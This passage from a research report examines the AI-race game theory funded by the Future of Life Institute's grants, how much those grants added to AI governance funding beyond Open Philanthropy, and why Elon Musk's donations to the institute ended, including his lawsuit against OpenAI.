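Han and colleagues then imagined a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and sometimes copy one another's strategies. The more a developer earns, the more likely others are to copy it. At the team's usual setting, a developer has a 50 per cent chance of copying someone who earns the same and about a 73 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 10 more. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

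In a large population, unsafe development takes over more easily than safe development if it earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When the prize is much larger than the market income, *b* and *c* hardly matter. A safe developer then earns *B*/2*W* against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Comparing the totals, safe development spreads only if

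*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones if *B*/2*W* is greater than (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 0.78 and 0.33, which divide short races into three zones. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without any rules. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and makes developers richer on average. Between the two, unsafe development spreads even though developers would all earn more if they all chose safety.

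The arithmetic also shows that the dilemma is harder in some parts of the middle zone than in others. Above about 0.67, a developer whose rival is safe does best by being safe too. Developers who had already agreed on safety would then have little reason to break the agreement, though it would be hard to reach if everyone started out cutting corners. Below 0.67, each developer gains by breaking the agreement, so it would need enforcement.

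More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Starting safe and then copying the rival, which helps people cooperate in many repeated games, doesn't help in a short race either, because the careful developer has already fallen behind by the time it responds.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

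In the middle zone, a rule that makes every developer act safely raises each one's payoff, from 30.8 to 51 at *p* = 0.6. At *p* = 0.2 the same rule lowers it from 61.6 to 51, and at *p* = 0.9 it changes nothing because developers already act safely. Han and colleagues therefore warned against regulating without knowing how risky and how fast the race is.

A regulator is unlikely to know *p* well enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4, but that uncertainty is not a clear reason to leave developers alone. If every value of *p* is equally likely and the rule costs nothing to enforce, a universal safety rule gives each developer 51 in this example, compared with an average of about 48 without a rule. An expensive or badly designed rule would reverse this small difference.

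Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to everyone else. When they considered disasters that also hurt rival developers, the thresholds for short races stayed the same. If a disaster harmed people outside the race, unsafe development would be best for society under a narrower range of conditions, and the case for regulation would be stronger than their thresholds suggest.

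In long races, where the prize is so far away that market income matters more, they found a zone in which developers are too cautious. More surprisingly, they suggested that regulators should encourage risk-taking there. At *p* = 0.4, for example, two unsafe developers each earn 1.2 per round after allowing for disaster, while two safe ones each earn 1. Safe behaviour can still win because some developers start safe and then copy their rivals, and such a developer earns about 2 against an unsafe rival.

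This result depends on a questionable feature of the payoffs. A developer that copies an unsafe rival behaves unsafely in almost every round, but Han and colleagues apply the risk of disaster only to the developer that is always unsafe. If both faced the risk, the copier would also earn about 1.2, and unsafe development would spread without encouragement. Their own extension supports this. When rivals also lose their earnings in a disaster, the zone of excessive caution shrinks and then disappears. The advice on short races is much more robust.

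### Punishing rivals and rewarding them

The proposal was to compare rewards with punishments, and incentives between competitors with incentives from institutions. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied incentives between competitors. A safe developer could slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but would lose some speed itself. It could also speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff, again losing some speed.

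If punishment slows both developers equally, and enough to stop the unsafe one completely, neither finishes the race. The unsafe developer then gets no prize from meeting a punisher, and safe behaviour spreads throughout the middle zone. Under some conditions, however, punishment can also hold back unsafe development that would have made the developers better off. In several scenarios, rewards encouraged safety without this drawback and also sped up development.

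*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which also credits the FLI grant, extended the model to developers who differ from one another. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the research, repeated the warning that sanctions applied regardless of conditions can reduce welfare in a short race. It also rejected leaving AI development unregulated.

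The model's simplicity has drawn criticism. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, objected that researchers have concentrated on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist. Without one large prize, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker. Han and colleagues had also acknowledged in 2019 that they treated general AI as the product of a single race and ignored the possibility that accidents would make the public distrust AI and delay everyone.

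### Testing the race on people and language models

Seven years after the first model, Han and a colleague in Brussels tested the game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). They paired up participants and used the same payoffs per round as in the table above. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The winner's chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

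The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that people would behave differently at 60 and 90 per cent. The race model gives good reason to expect this, because for an average race of nine rounds with the experiment's prize of 100, safe development should start to spread at about 66 per cent, between the two groups. But participants chose unsafe development equally often in both groups. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

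The state of the race did matter. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. First-round choices also predicted later ones. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as the risks that individual developers take. They found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

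The results also gave the team reason to change its model. In 2020 it had found that adding a developer who copies its rival made no difference in a short race. The new version includes developers who copy, some of whom start out unsafe. It fits the experiment's broad pattern, with only a small difference between the two higher-risk groups, but it fits best when the researchers assume that people often choose almost at random.

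Han's next collaborators, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), replaced the players with language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, they tested seven models in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they asked 41 questions about the rules, payoffs and current state of a race to check whether the models understood the game. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to write their answers, could change their later choices even though the game was the same.

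Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices also responded differently to risk, to their rivals and to their position in the race. Adding competitors did not affect them all in the same way, whereas in the 2019 model it always favoured unsafe development. Pham and colleagues called their findings exploratory and did not treat the models as substitutes for human participants.

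## How much did the rounds add to governance money from outside Open Philanthropy?

Counted narrowly, the two rounds added roughly $2 million to AI governance funding from outside Open Philanthropy. FLI's grants made up about half of the spending on long-term AI strategy in 2016, but wider work on AI policy soon had much richer funders. Some of the research would have gone ahead anyway, because several grantees already had salaries, other funders or projects under way. The money probably helped most by arriving a year or two before Open Philanthropy began to fund governance on a similar scale.

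### What it means for a grant to add something

Suppose a foundation gives a law lecturer $100,000 to write a book about AI. If everyone else together spends only $100,000 on the subject, the grant is large. But if another foundation would otherwise have paid her, the grant adds money to the field only if that foundation spends its $100,000 on something else in the field. And if she would have written the book anyway in her own time, the field has more money but no more research.

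Evaluators use "additionality" to mean the money or work that would not have existed without a grant. A grant can be very large relative to the rest of its field and still have low additionality.

### How much everyone was spending on strategy

The figures for FHI's and MIRI's spending in 2014 come from a survey of budgets that Seb Farquhar wrote in February 2017 for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which held one of the FLI grants. AI Impacts republished the survey. Farquhar's spreadsheet lists yearly budgets for 45 programmes from 2014 to 2017. The rows add up to his published totals for 2014 and 2015, and match his 2016 total to within rounding.

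Farquhar included organisations that described their work as reducing the existential risk from superintelligent machines, or that people in the field named to him. He used published budgets where he could and otherwise relied on conversations and guesses. He counted money when researchers spent it, not when a funder announced it. He assumed that FLI's winners spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later.

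He classed ten of the programmes as "AI strategy".

| Programme | 2016 ($ million) | 2017, forecast ($ million) | Paid for by FLI's 2015 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, apart from SAIRC | 0.70 | 1.30 | No |
| SAIRC | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| AI and the financial system (Michigan) | 0.07 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Mechanism design for AI (Harvard) | 0.07 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Uncertainty in AI safety (Centre for Effective Altruism) | 0.04 | 0.04 | Yes |
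| Paths to superintelligence (GCRI) | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Transition to the AI economy (Stanford) | 0.03 | 0.02 | Yes |
| AI Impacts | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Global Politics of AI | 0.02 | 0.10 | No |
| Scaling up AI systems (Cornell) | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| **All strategy** | **1.50** | **2.14** | |
| **From FLI's round** | **0.78 (52%)** | **0.74 (35%)** | |

Two of these programmes hardly belong under strategy, and neither is in this report's broad count of governance grants. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result, and the Harvard team wanted to apply it to the internal structure of AI systems. The Cornell project drew on the theory of how much computing a problem needs as it grows.

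Farquhar also left out two of the three grants in the narrow count for 2015, Roff's on autonomous weapons and Asaro's on liability. This is probably because he excluded near-term AI policy, although the Michigan project on financial markets was also about near-term problems.

These errors almost cancel out. Removing the Harvard and Cornell projects and adding Roff's and Asaro's grants, spent at the rate Farquhar assumed, makes FLI's contribution $0.79 million of $1.51 million in 2016 and $0.75 million of $2.15 million in 2017. Its shares stay at 52 and 35 per cent. Including the Hastings Center workshops and the Oxford code of ethics, which Farquhar classed as outreach and ethics, raises them to 56 and 38 per cent.

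The result is more sensitive to the two large programmes. FHI's 2016 budget figure came from a conversation. If the true figure was $1 million instead of $0.7 million, FLI's share in Farquhar's own table would fall from 52 to 43 per cent. He also counted all of SAIRC as strategy, although one of its two research fellows did technical work. If half of SAIRC's budget was technical, the corrected shares fall to about 43 per cent for 2016 and 26 per cent for 2017. The 2017 forecast is weaker still, as Farquhar called his figures for that year "a very loose guess".

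Strategy spending rose 61 per cent, from $0.93 million in 2015 to $1.50 million in 2016. Farquhar's article puts the growth at about 20 per cent, which does not match his own rows, so he may have grouped the programmes differently. Spending from FLI's round rose by $0.65 million while FHI's other spending fell by $0.10 million, so FLI's grants account for more than the whole increase. FHI may have moved some existing work onto the new grant, with part of SAIRC's money replacing other funding, but a $0.10 million difference between two rough estimates is too small to show whether it did.

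### Taking out Open Philanthropy's share

About 17 per cent of FLI's 2015 money came from Open Philanthropy, so it cannot count as money from elsewhere.

Nobody can say which projects the $1,186,000 paid for. If the eight or so projects that Open Philanthropy placed below the funding line were of average size, excluding Bostrom's centre from the average, they would cost about $1.16 million, nearly the same as its contribution. But without the extra money, FLI might have kept some of those eight and cut other projects' budgets, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have gone into larger awards for projects that would have won anyway. Open Philanthropy did not name the eight because it mostly avoided naming projects, so as not to damage their reputations unfairly.

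Open Philanthropy also affected the round in ways other than funding. Dario Amodei, its adviser on the review panel, argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably have failed at the first stage without him. Howie Lempel, the staff member who handled the grant, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects. Any of these could have been policy projects.

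The simplest approach is to deduct 17 per cent from every 2015 award, which lowers the narrow count for 2015 from $1.75 million to $1.46 million. Adding the 2018 awards brings the total from outside Open Philanthropy to $1.96 million on the narrow count and about $2.7 million on the broad count.

Other assumptions give similar results. Open Philanthropy explained that its grant was for additional "project proposals", and centres were a separate category. If none of its money went to Bostrom's centre, it contributed at most the $253,892 for Roff and Asaro to the narrow count, and between $2.0 million and $2.25 million came from elsewhere.

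The same 17 per cent deduction reduces FLI's 2016 spending from $0.78 million to $0.65 million, about 47 per cent of that year's strategy spending from outside Open Philanthropy. The calculation does not work for 2017, because Open Philanthropy gave FHI almost $2 million that March and some of it probably paid for strategy research.

Musk paid for all ten awards in 2018, but FLI needed staff to run the competition. Open Philanthropy gave FLI general support grants of $100,000 in 2016, $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018, so it indirectly helped support the second round too.

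### What Open Philanthropy spent on governance

Open Philanthropy's governance grants began small and grew very quickly after 2018. At the end of 2020, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed every grant it had made at least partly for governance, with a guess at whether governance accounted for more than 90 per cent of the grant, 35 to 90 per cent, or less than 35 per cent. The table includes grants in the highest group up to 2020, and grants that were plainly for policy work after that.

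| Year | Number of grants | Grants include | FLI's awards, narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | | $1,753,892 |
| 2016 | 1 | George Mason University, for the economist Robin Hanson | |
| 2017 | 3 | UCLA School of Law, $1,536,222; Yale, for Dafoe, $299,320 | |
| 2018 | 3 | Oxford, for Dafoe, $429,770; Wilson Center, $400,000 | $500,747 |
| 2019 | 1 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55,000,000 | |
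| 2020 | 14 | GovAI, $450,000 | |
| 2021 | at least 2 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $8,000,000; CNAS, $101,187 | |
| 2022 | at least 8 | CNAS, $5,149,398; Rethink Priorities, $2,728,319; Wilson Center, $2,023,322 | |

The first grant similar in size to SAIRC's went to two scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles, in May 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. That was 22 months after FLI announced its first winners. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates Dafoe's first award to July 2017.

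Funding for the field grew sharply in 2019, when an Open Philanthropy grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises on national security and new technology. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* puts the award at $55 million, which is 24 times FLI's narrow count for both rounds combined. By August 2021 a new agreement had raised CSET's funding to more than $100 million over five years, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

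The eight clearest policy grants of 2022 add up to about $11.4 million, or about $25 million with a $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on AI trends. Open Philanthropy would probably have counted the MIT grant too, because it had put an earlier grant for MIT's Neil Thompson in its highest governance group. Totals from its database can also change. In April 2024 it updated the CNAS award from $4,816,710 to $5,149,398, the amount given in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

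Including grants that were only partly for governance would raise the totals for some years considerably. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards of up to £13.4 million to FHI over three years, and it had committed $12.25 million of this when Longterm Wiki copied the grant page. Open Philanthropy put the governance share below 35 per cent, so governance could have received up to $4.3 million. FLI's $500,747 for governance that year was equal to 60 per cent of the $829,770 in the table for Oxford and the Wilson Center, but adding $4.3 million for FHI would reduce that to about a tenth.

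### Other funders

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund was the largest newcomer. The Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the Hewlett Foundation and investor Jim Pallotta launched it in January 2017 with $27 million, according to Granted AI. Its first grants totalled $7.6 million, over three times FLI's narrow count. Most of that money went to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and $1.7 million went to seven other organisations, according to the MIT Media Lab.

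The Hewlett Foundation also gave CSET $2 million in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity, according to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. By July 2022, GovAI had received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The MacArthur Foundation supported work on autonomous weapons, and the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust funded research at FHI. FLI itself received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million in 2021, which made it a large potential funder.

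FLI's share of governance funding depends heavily on whether these funders are included. Farquhar counted only work on superintelligence. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund aimed to connect technical research with public policy, law and the social sciences, and it paid for public engagement and working projects. If the fund paid out a third of its first $7.6 million in 2017, and all of that counted as governance, FLI's share of that year's spending would fall from 35 to about 16 per cent. The one-third is an assumption, but any plausible figure would lower the share sharply.

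FLI's grants were a major part of funding for long-term AI strategy but a minor part of funding for AI policy in general. Roff and Asaro worked on weapons and liability, where other foundations and governments already funded research. The size of FLI's contribution is clearest for SAIRC, which worked on questions that almost no other funder supported in 2015.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict in 2017

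In its April 2017 review, Open Philanthropy sorted many of the 37 projects into groups and considered what would have happened without FLI.

Open Philanthropy identified six policy and strategy projects. It thought it was "somewhat likely" that at least some of them would have happened without the competition. It also thought it would probably not have funded them itself. It had reviewed the projects only briefly and had low confidence in the second judgement.

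The review mentions four other groups of projects. Daniel Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and were unlikely to have happened without FLI. The third group was the two grants for training in reasoning skills. The remaining eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway.

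Open Philanthropy did not list the six policy projects. This report's broad count has eleven grants for 2015, so Open Philanthropy must have used a narrower definition or put some of the grants in another group. Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace and Baum all had ties to effective altruism. If Open Philanthropy grouped their grants separately, seven policy grants remain, close to its six. Bostrom's $1.5 million would then fall under its judgement that similar work was somewhat likely to happen anyway. This is a guess, but it matters because his grant makes up most of the governance money.

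If Open Philanthropy would not have funded the policy projects, FLI's grants added outside money rather than replacing Open Philanthropy's. But if some of the researchers would have done the work anyway, that money bought less extra research. Open Philanthropy's low opinion of the six projects is also a judgement about their value, and a project that would not have happened without a grant may still not be very useful.

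Open Philanthropy's reluctance may have reflected its aims more than the quality of the proposals. It was willing to fund governance work, and a month later it gave UCLA $1.5 million for AI governance. But it cared mostly about catastrophic risks from very advanced AI, and research on tax, liability or existing weapons would have been further from that purpose.

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had also explained why it was wary of many policy goals. It argued that a funder often cannot tell whether achieving a goal, such as tighter regulation, would do good or harm. In its example, a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If the chance of benefit stays the same but there is also a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20. A funder that reasons this way would prefer research that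 clarifies which goals are good, and would pass over some projects with a fixed recommendation in mind.

### How far to trust the review

Open Philanthropy's reviewers had reasons to judge the round favourably. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of it, and Dewey, one of the two people whose views the review relied on, had helped FLI run it before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. FLI's staff also read the review before publication.

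Open Philanthropy admitted that its grant probably had a fairly small effect on the round's wider benefits. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. These admissions went against their own interest, so they are more credible than praise would have been.

The timing is a bigger weakness. Grantees had been at work for only a year and a half, and the largest products of the policy grants, including the report on malicious use of AI, had not yet appeared. Open Philanthropy had read first-year reports only for the eight projects near the funding line, and it thought six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

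Open Philanthropy had already taken a similar view in August 2015, when it thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found other money, though "far from clear" that most would have. It did not treat this as a serious problem, because it wanted the round as a whole to succeed and feared that rejected researchers would lose interest in the subject. That argument applies best to computer scientists who might otherwise have ignored AI safety, and is weaker for people like Bostrom and Grace, who were already committed to it.

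### Which work would have gone ahead anyway?

Dafoe's grant is the clearest case of FLI's money adding little. Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for his research in 2017, to hire two full-time research assistants and cover travel and conferences, and gave Oxford $429,770 for the same work after he moved. FLI's $276,000 was 27 per cent of the three grants together. Open Philanthropy had already given the research more than twice as much as FLI did, so it would probably have made up much of the difference if FLI had turned him down. In that case, FLI's grant freed Open Philanthropy's money for other uses.

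FLI funded AI Impacts before Open Philanthropy began to support it in 2016. FHI's support ran out in September 2015, and Grace relied on FLI's grant for the next year, so the grant may have covered a gap of no more than about a year. But the survey of AI researchers began in that year, and a pause could have delayed or ended the survey.

SAIRC matters most and is harder to judge. Bostrom would have kept writing without the FLI grant, but FHI would probably have hired Brundage later or not at all. Open Philanthropy's list has no grant to FHI before 2017, and FHI's other strategy spending was flat or falling in 2016. Some of the centre's papers would have appeared anyway, but the workshop on malicious use and the report that followed probably depended on Brundage's post.

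Roff and Moyes were already working together, and Asaro was a salaried professor who had written about autonomous weapons for years, so both lines of research would have continued in some form. But scholars often do not begin work as slow and expensive as Roff's database without a grant. Among the projects funded by small grants, Han's race model is the most likely to have depended on the money. Open Philanthropy's list to 2020 has no award for him, and his papers continued to credit FLI's grant for years. Without it, he might well have applied the same mathematics to another subject.

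Any estimate of how much the grants added involves guesswork. If half of the work depended on them, the $2 million from outside Open Philanthropy paid for about $1 million of research that would not otherwise have existed. The estimate depends mostly on the fraction assumed for SAIRC, because its grant was so large.

Open Philanthropy said it had underestimated a related risk, that some researchers present their existing work as AI safety to win a grant, then carry on as before. It was writing about technical research, but policy scholars can do the same, in some ways more easily, because a scholar of arms control or labour economics needs to change only a few examples to make a proposal about AI.

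### Was early money worth more?

The best argument for the grants is that they came early, because a later funder with much more money needs people and institutions to give it to. When Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. By 2017, when Open Philanthropy was ready to fund governance, FHI already had a small group working on it, and Dafoe planned to spend part of his Yale grant there.

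A small grant can also have very large effects at the right moment. Open Philanthropy gave the example of the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, which in 1991 funded a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose law funded the destruction of more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. But the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when they read the report, so it is unclear how much it added. The task force also had a specific problem to address and lawmakers ready to act, both of which SAIRC and the smaller FLI grantees lacked in 2015.

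The case against the grants is that they were too small and too short to give the field new subjects. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how little many of the projects cost, often an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, which is less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. FLI also issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan and to get university approval for new staff. Apart from the centre, most of the groups that Farquhar found working on AI strategy paid low salaries or none.

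By his figures, strategy's share of the field's spending also fell, from 46 per cent in 2014 to 23 per cent in 2016, and he forecast about a fifth for 2017. FLI slowed the decline, because strategy made up about a third of its grantees' spending in 2016. Without those grantees, strategy's share would have been only 17 per cent. But technical research grew much faster, largely because of new teams at companies such as DeepMind. Farquhar thought that non-technical work lagged because it had no clear route for training new people, and he suggested a master's or doctoral course.

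The wider benefits that Open Philanthropy credited to the round were nearly all technical too. They included a machine learning workshop, and possibly both a National Science Foundation call for proposals and a research programme on AI that can explain itself at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The only one with much bearing on policy was somewhat more accurate and sympathetic press coverage of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy was not sure how much of this the grants had caused.

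The argument from timing is convincing for SAIRC, which used its money to hire people who stayed in the field, and to a lesser extent for AI Impacts. It is much weaker for the grants on weapons, liability, taxes and research ethics. These subjects had other funders, and FLI's support was too brief to build a lasting group around any of them. Farquhar had warned of a "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants that supported both FHI and FLI's first winners were due to end. FHI received its multi-million-pound award from Open Philanthropy that year. Roff's and Asaro's subjects did not fit FLI's second call, and Open Philanthropy had probably not wanted to fund the first round's policy projects. It later paid CNAS for research on risks from military AI, but Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates that $101,187 award to September 2021.

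## Why did Musk's giving not continue?

Musk's private charity, the Musk Foundation, gave FLI $4 million in 2021, twice what FLI awarded in the 2018 round. But he never paid for a third competition, and any gifts since 2021 were probably small. The best-documented reason the payments ended is that he had promised a fixed sum, but this doesn't explain why he made no second pledge. Musk does not seem to have explained this, so any account of his motives is partly guesswork.

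### What FLI received after the pledge

US charities file yearly tax returns. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* collects FLI's, which give total contributions without naming the donors.

| Year | Contributions to FLI | Musk's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1 million | FLI was spending his first-round money |
| 2016 | $3.3 million | FLI was spending his first-round money |
| 2017 | $2.3 million | FLI was spending his first-round money |
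| 2018 | $2.7 million | $2 million for the second round |
| 2019 | $2.4 million | Unknown |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | Unknown |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $4 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $21,898 at most |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | Unknown |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | Unknown |

These totals can leave out money that went directly to researchers from the account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. For 2015, for instance, FLI's return lists $1.7 million in expenses, while its annual report lists $2.9 million. But Musk can't have given FLI itself more than these totals. In 2020 it received only $481,825 in total, including $176,000 from Open Philanthropy.

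The returns also give some evidence about the unexplained part of the pledge. FLI had net assets of $1.5 million at the end of 2017, so at least some of the $2 million it awarded the following summer must have arrived in 2018 or later, either from Musk or from the Silicon Valley account. This fits the idea that he paid in instalments. FLI then received $2.4 million in 2019, of which Open Philanthropy gave $100,000. If the rest included a final instalment from Musk, it would account for most of the missing $2 million to $2.7 million, but Tallinn or another donor could just as easily have given that money.

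The 2021 gift is better documented. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reported it from a Musk Foundation tax filing that Bloomberg had obtained, and FLI's own return is consistent with it. According to InfluenceWatch, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million that year, which leaves about $4.7 million from everyone else. Musk's gift would be 85 per cent of that.

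At least $1.3 million of the $4 million gift went beyond Musk's $10 million pledge. He had funded between $7.3 million and $7.8 million of the two rounds, so the gift brought his total to at least $11.3 million.

Alexander did not report what the gift was for. FLI's 2021 return is the first to list any salaries, and the highest-paid person listed was the director of US and international policy. Musk's money may have helped pay for FLI's move into policy work, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and Buterin's gift could have covered the cost many times over.

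Musk is unlikely to have made another large gift after 2021. FLI put its 2023 income at $624,714, including $600,000 from one unnamed person, according to InfluenceWatch. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024. Both figures are far below the contributions on the tax returns, probably because the returns include money from organisations that FLI had set up. The Bundestag lobby register (2026), in which organisations that lobby the German parliament disclose their finances, attributes nearly all of FLI's €38.5 million in donations for 2025 to one of the organisations FLI had set up, the Lightcone Foundation. All other donors together gave less than €40,000.

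Press reports in March 2023 overstated Musk's importance to FLI. A Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'*, described FLI as "primarily funded" by the Musk Foundation, along with the London effective altruism group Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It cited the EU's transparency register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU institutions. DW repeated the claim. Reuters later corrected a follow-up story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to call the Musk Foundation "a major, not the primary donor". Even in 2021, the foundation's $4 million was less than 1 per cent of what FLI received.

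The possible explanations for Musk's behaviour lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| He had promised a fixed sum | Payments end when FLI has spent it | FLI's documents |
| His AI money went to OpenAI | FLI gets less while he funds OpenAI | Sums from the trial, but the link to FLI is inference |
| He preferred to build AI himself | He gives less to outside researchers as his own projects grow | Inference |
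| His foundation gives irregularly | One-off gifts, long gaps and few renewals | Tax filings |
| FLI needed him less | Gifts end after Buterin's donation, not before | Tax filings and FLI's statements, but the effect on Musk is inference |
| He and FLI grew apart | Public disagreement and an end to his endorsements | Inference |

### The pledge was a fixed sum

Both competitions drew on the same $10 million pledge, which suggests that Musk never committed to funding FLI indefinitely and did not withdraw his support. FLI's income is consistent with this. It was between $2.1 million and $3.3 million every year from 2015 to 2019, then fell by four-fifths in 2020, when the last of the pledge would have run out.

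But donors often renew a grant that has gone well. By the summer of 2018, Musk's pledge had helped produce more than 40 papers, a new Oxford research group and a good deal of friendly press coverage for less than $8 million. His 2021 gift also shows that he did not regard the pledge as his last donation to FLI. So the fixed sum explains why payments stopped around 2019, but the other explanations have to account for why he did not renew his support.

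### His money went to OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, five months after FLI announced its first winners. He put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is about five times what he paid for FLI's two rounds. OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that his direct donations stopped in 2017, the Daily Journal reported. If he gave the whole sum in 2016 and 2017, it averaged $19 million a year, compared with the $2 million a year he allowed FLI to spend.

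The Musk Foundation gave $25 million directly to non-profits between 2002 and 2018, and nearly half of it went to OpenAI, according to Wikiwand's *Musk Foundation*, so at least two-thirds of the $38 million must have reached OpenAI by other routes.

FLI's income rose by more than half in 2016, even though Musk had begun paying for OpenAI, as one would expect if he had already committed the money for the first round. Any effect on his giving to FLI would have come later. The signs of one are that the second competition was half the size FLI had planned and that no new pledge followed.

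Musk could very likely have afforded to fund both FLI and OpenAI. While he was funding OpenAI, another $2 million a year for FLI would have increased his giving to the two by only about a tenth. When his donations to OpenAI stopped, he did not increase his support for FLI. More plausibly, OpenAI took his attention. FLI relied on a confidential panel to choose projects across dozens of universities, whereas Musk was a founder of OpenAI and could influence its research directly. A donor who wanted that kind of influence would have preferred OpenAI.

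The choice mattered for governance because FLI put about a quarter of its money into the subject. If FLI had received the $38 million and divided it the same way, about $9.5 million would have gone to governance, more than four times what it got. But FLI might have struggled to spend that much well, because there were too few very strong proposals in 2015.

### The lawsuit over OpenAI

Musk later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions, according to The Decoder (2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss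 the claims "on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

The case was decided on the deadline, so the jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk announced an appeal and wrote that the only open question was when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

The case was still going on in August. According to a Chinese-language review on Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary website, Musk could not ordinarily appeal until the judge had dealt with his remaining claims. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, but by mid-August she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. In the remaining claims, which are mostly about competition, Musk and his company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals through exclusive deals on investment, technology and computing power.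 The judge has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, and on 10 August Musk and xAI filed their answer to OpenAI's counterclaims.

Musk's belief that OpenAI misused his money may have led him to avoid other AI charities. This could help explain why he has given FLI nothing substantial in recent years, but it does not explain the earlier gap. He gave FLI $4 million in 2021, two years after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. At trial he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. So by his own account, OpenAI had not yet betrayed him when a third FLI competition would have been due.

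### He preferred to build AI himself

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it has since merged with SpaceX. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts its valuation at about $97 billion. He had co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. Neuralink is weaker evidence because its devices are medical, though Musk has presented them as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines.

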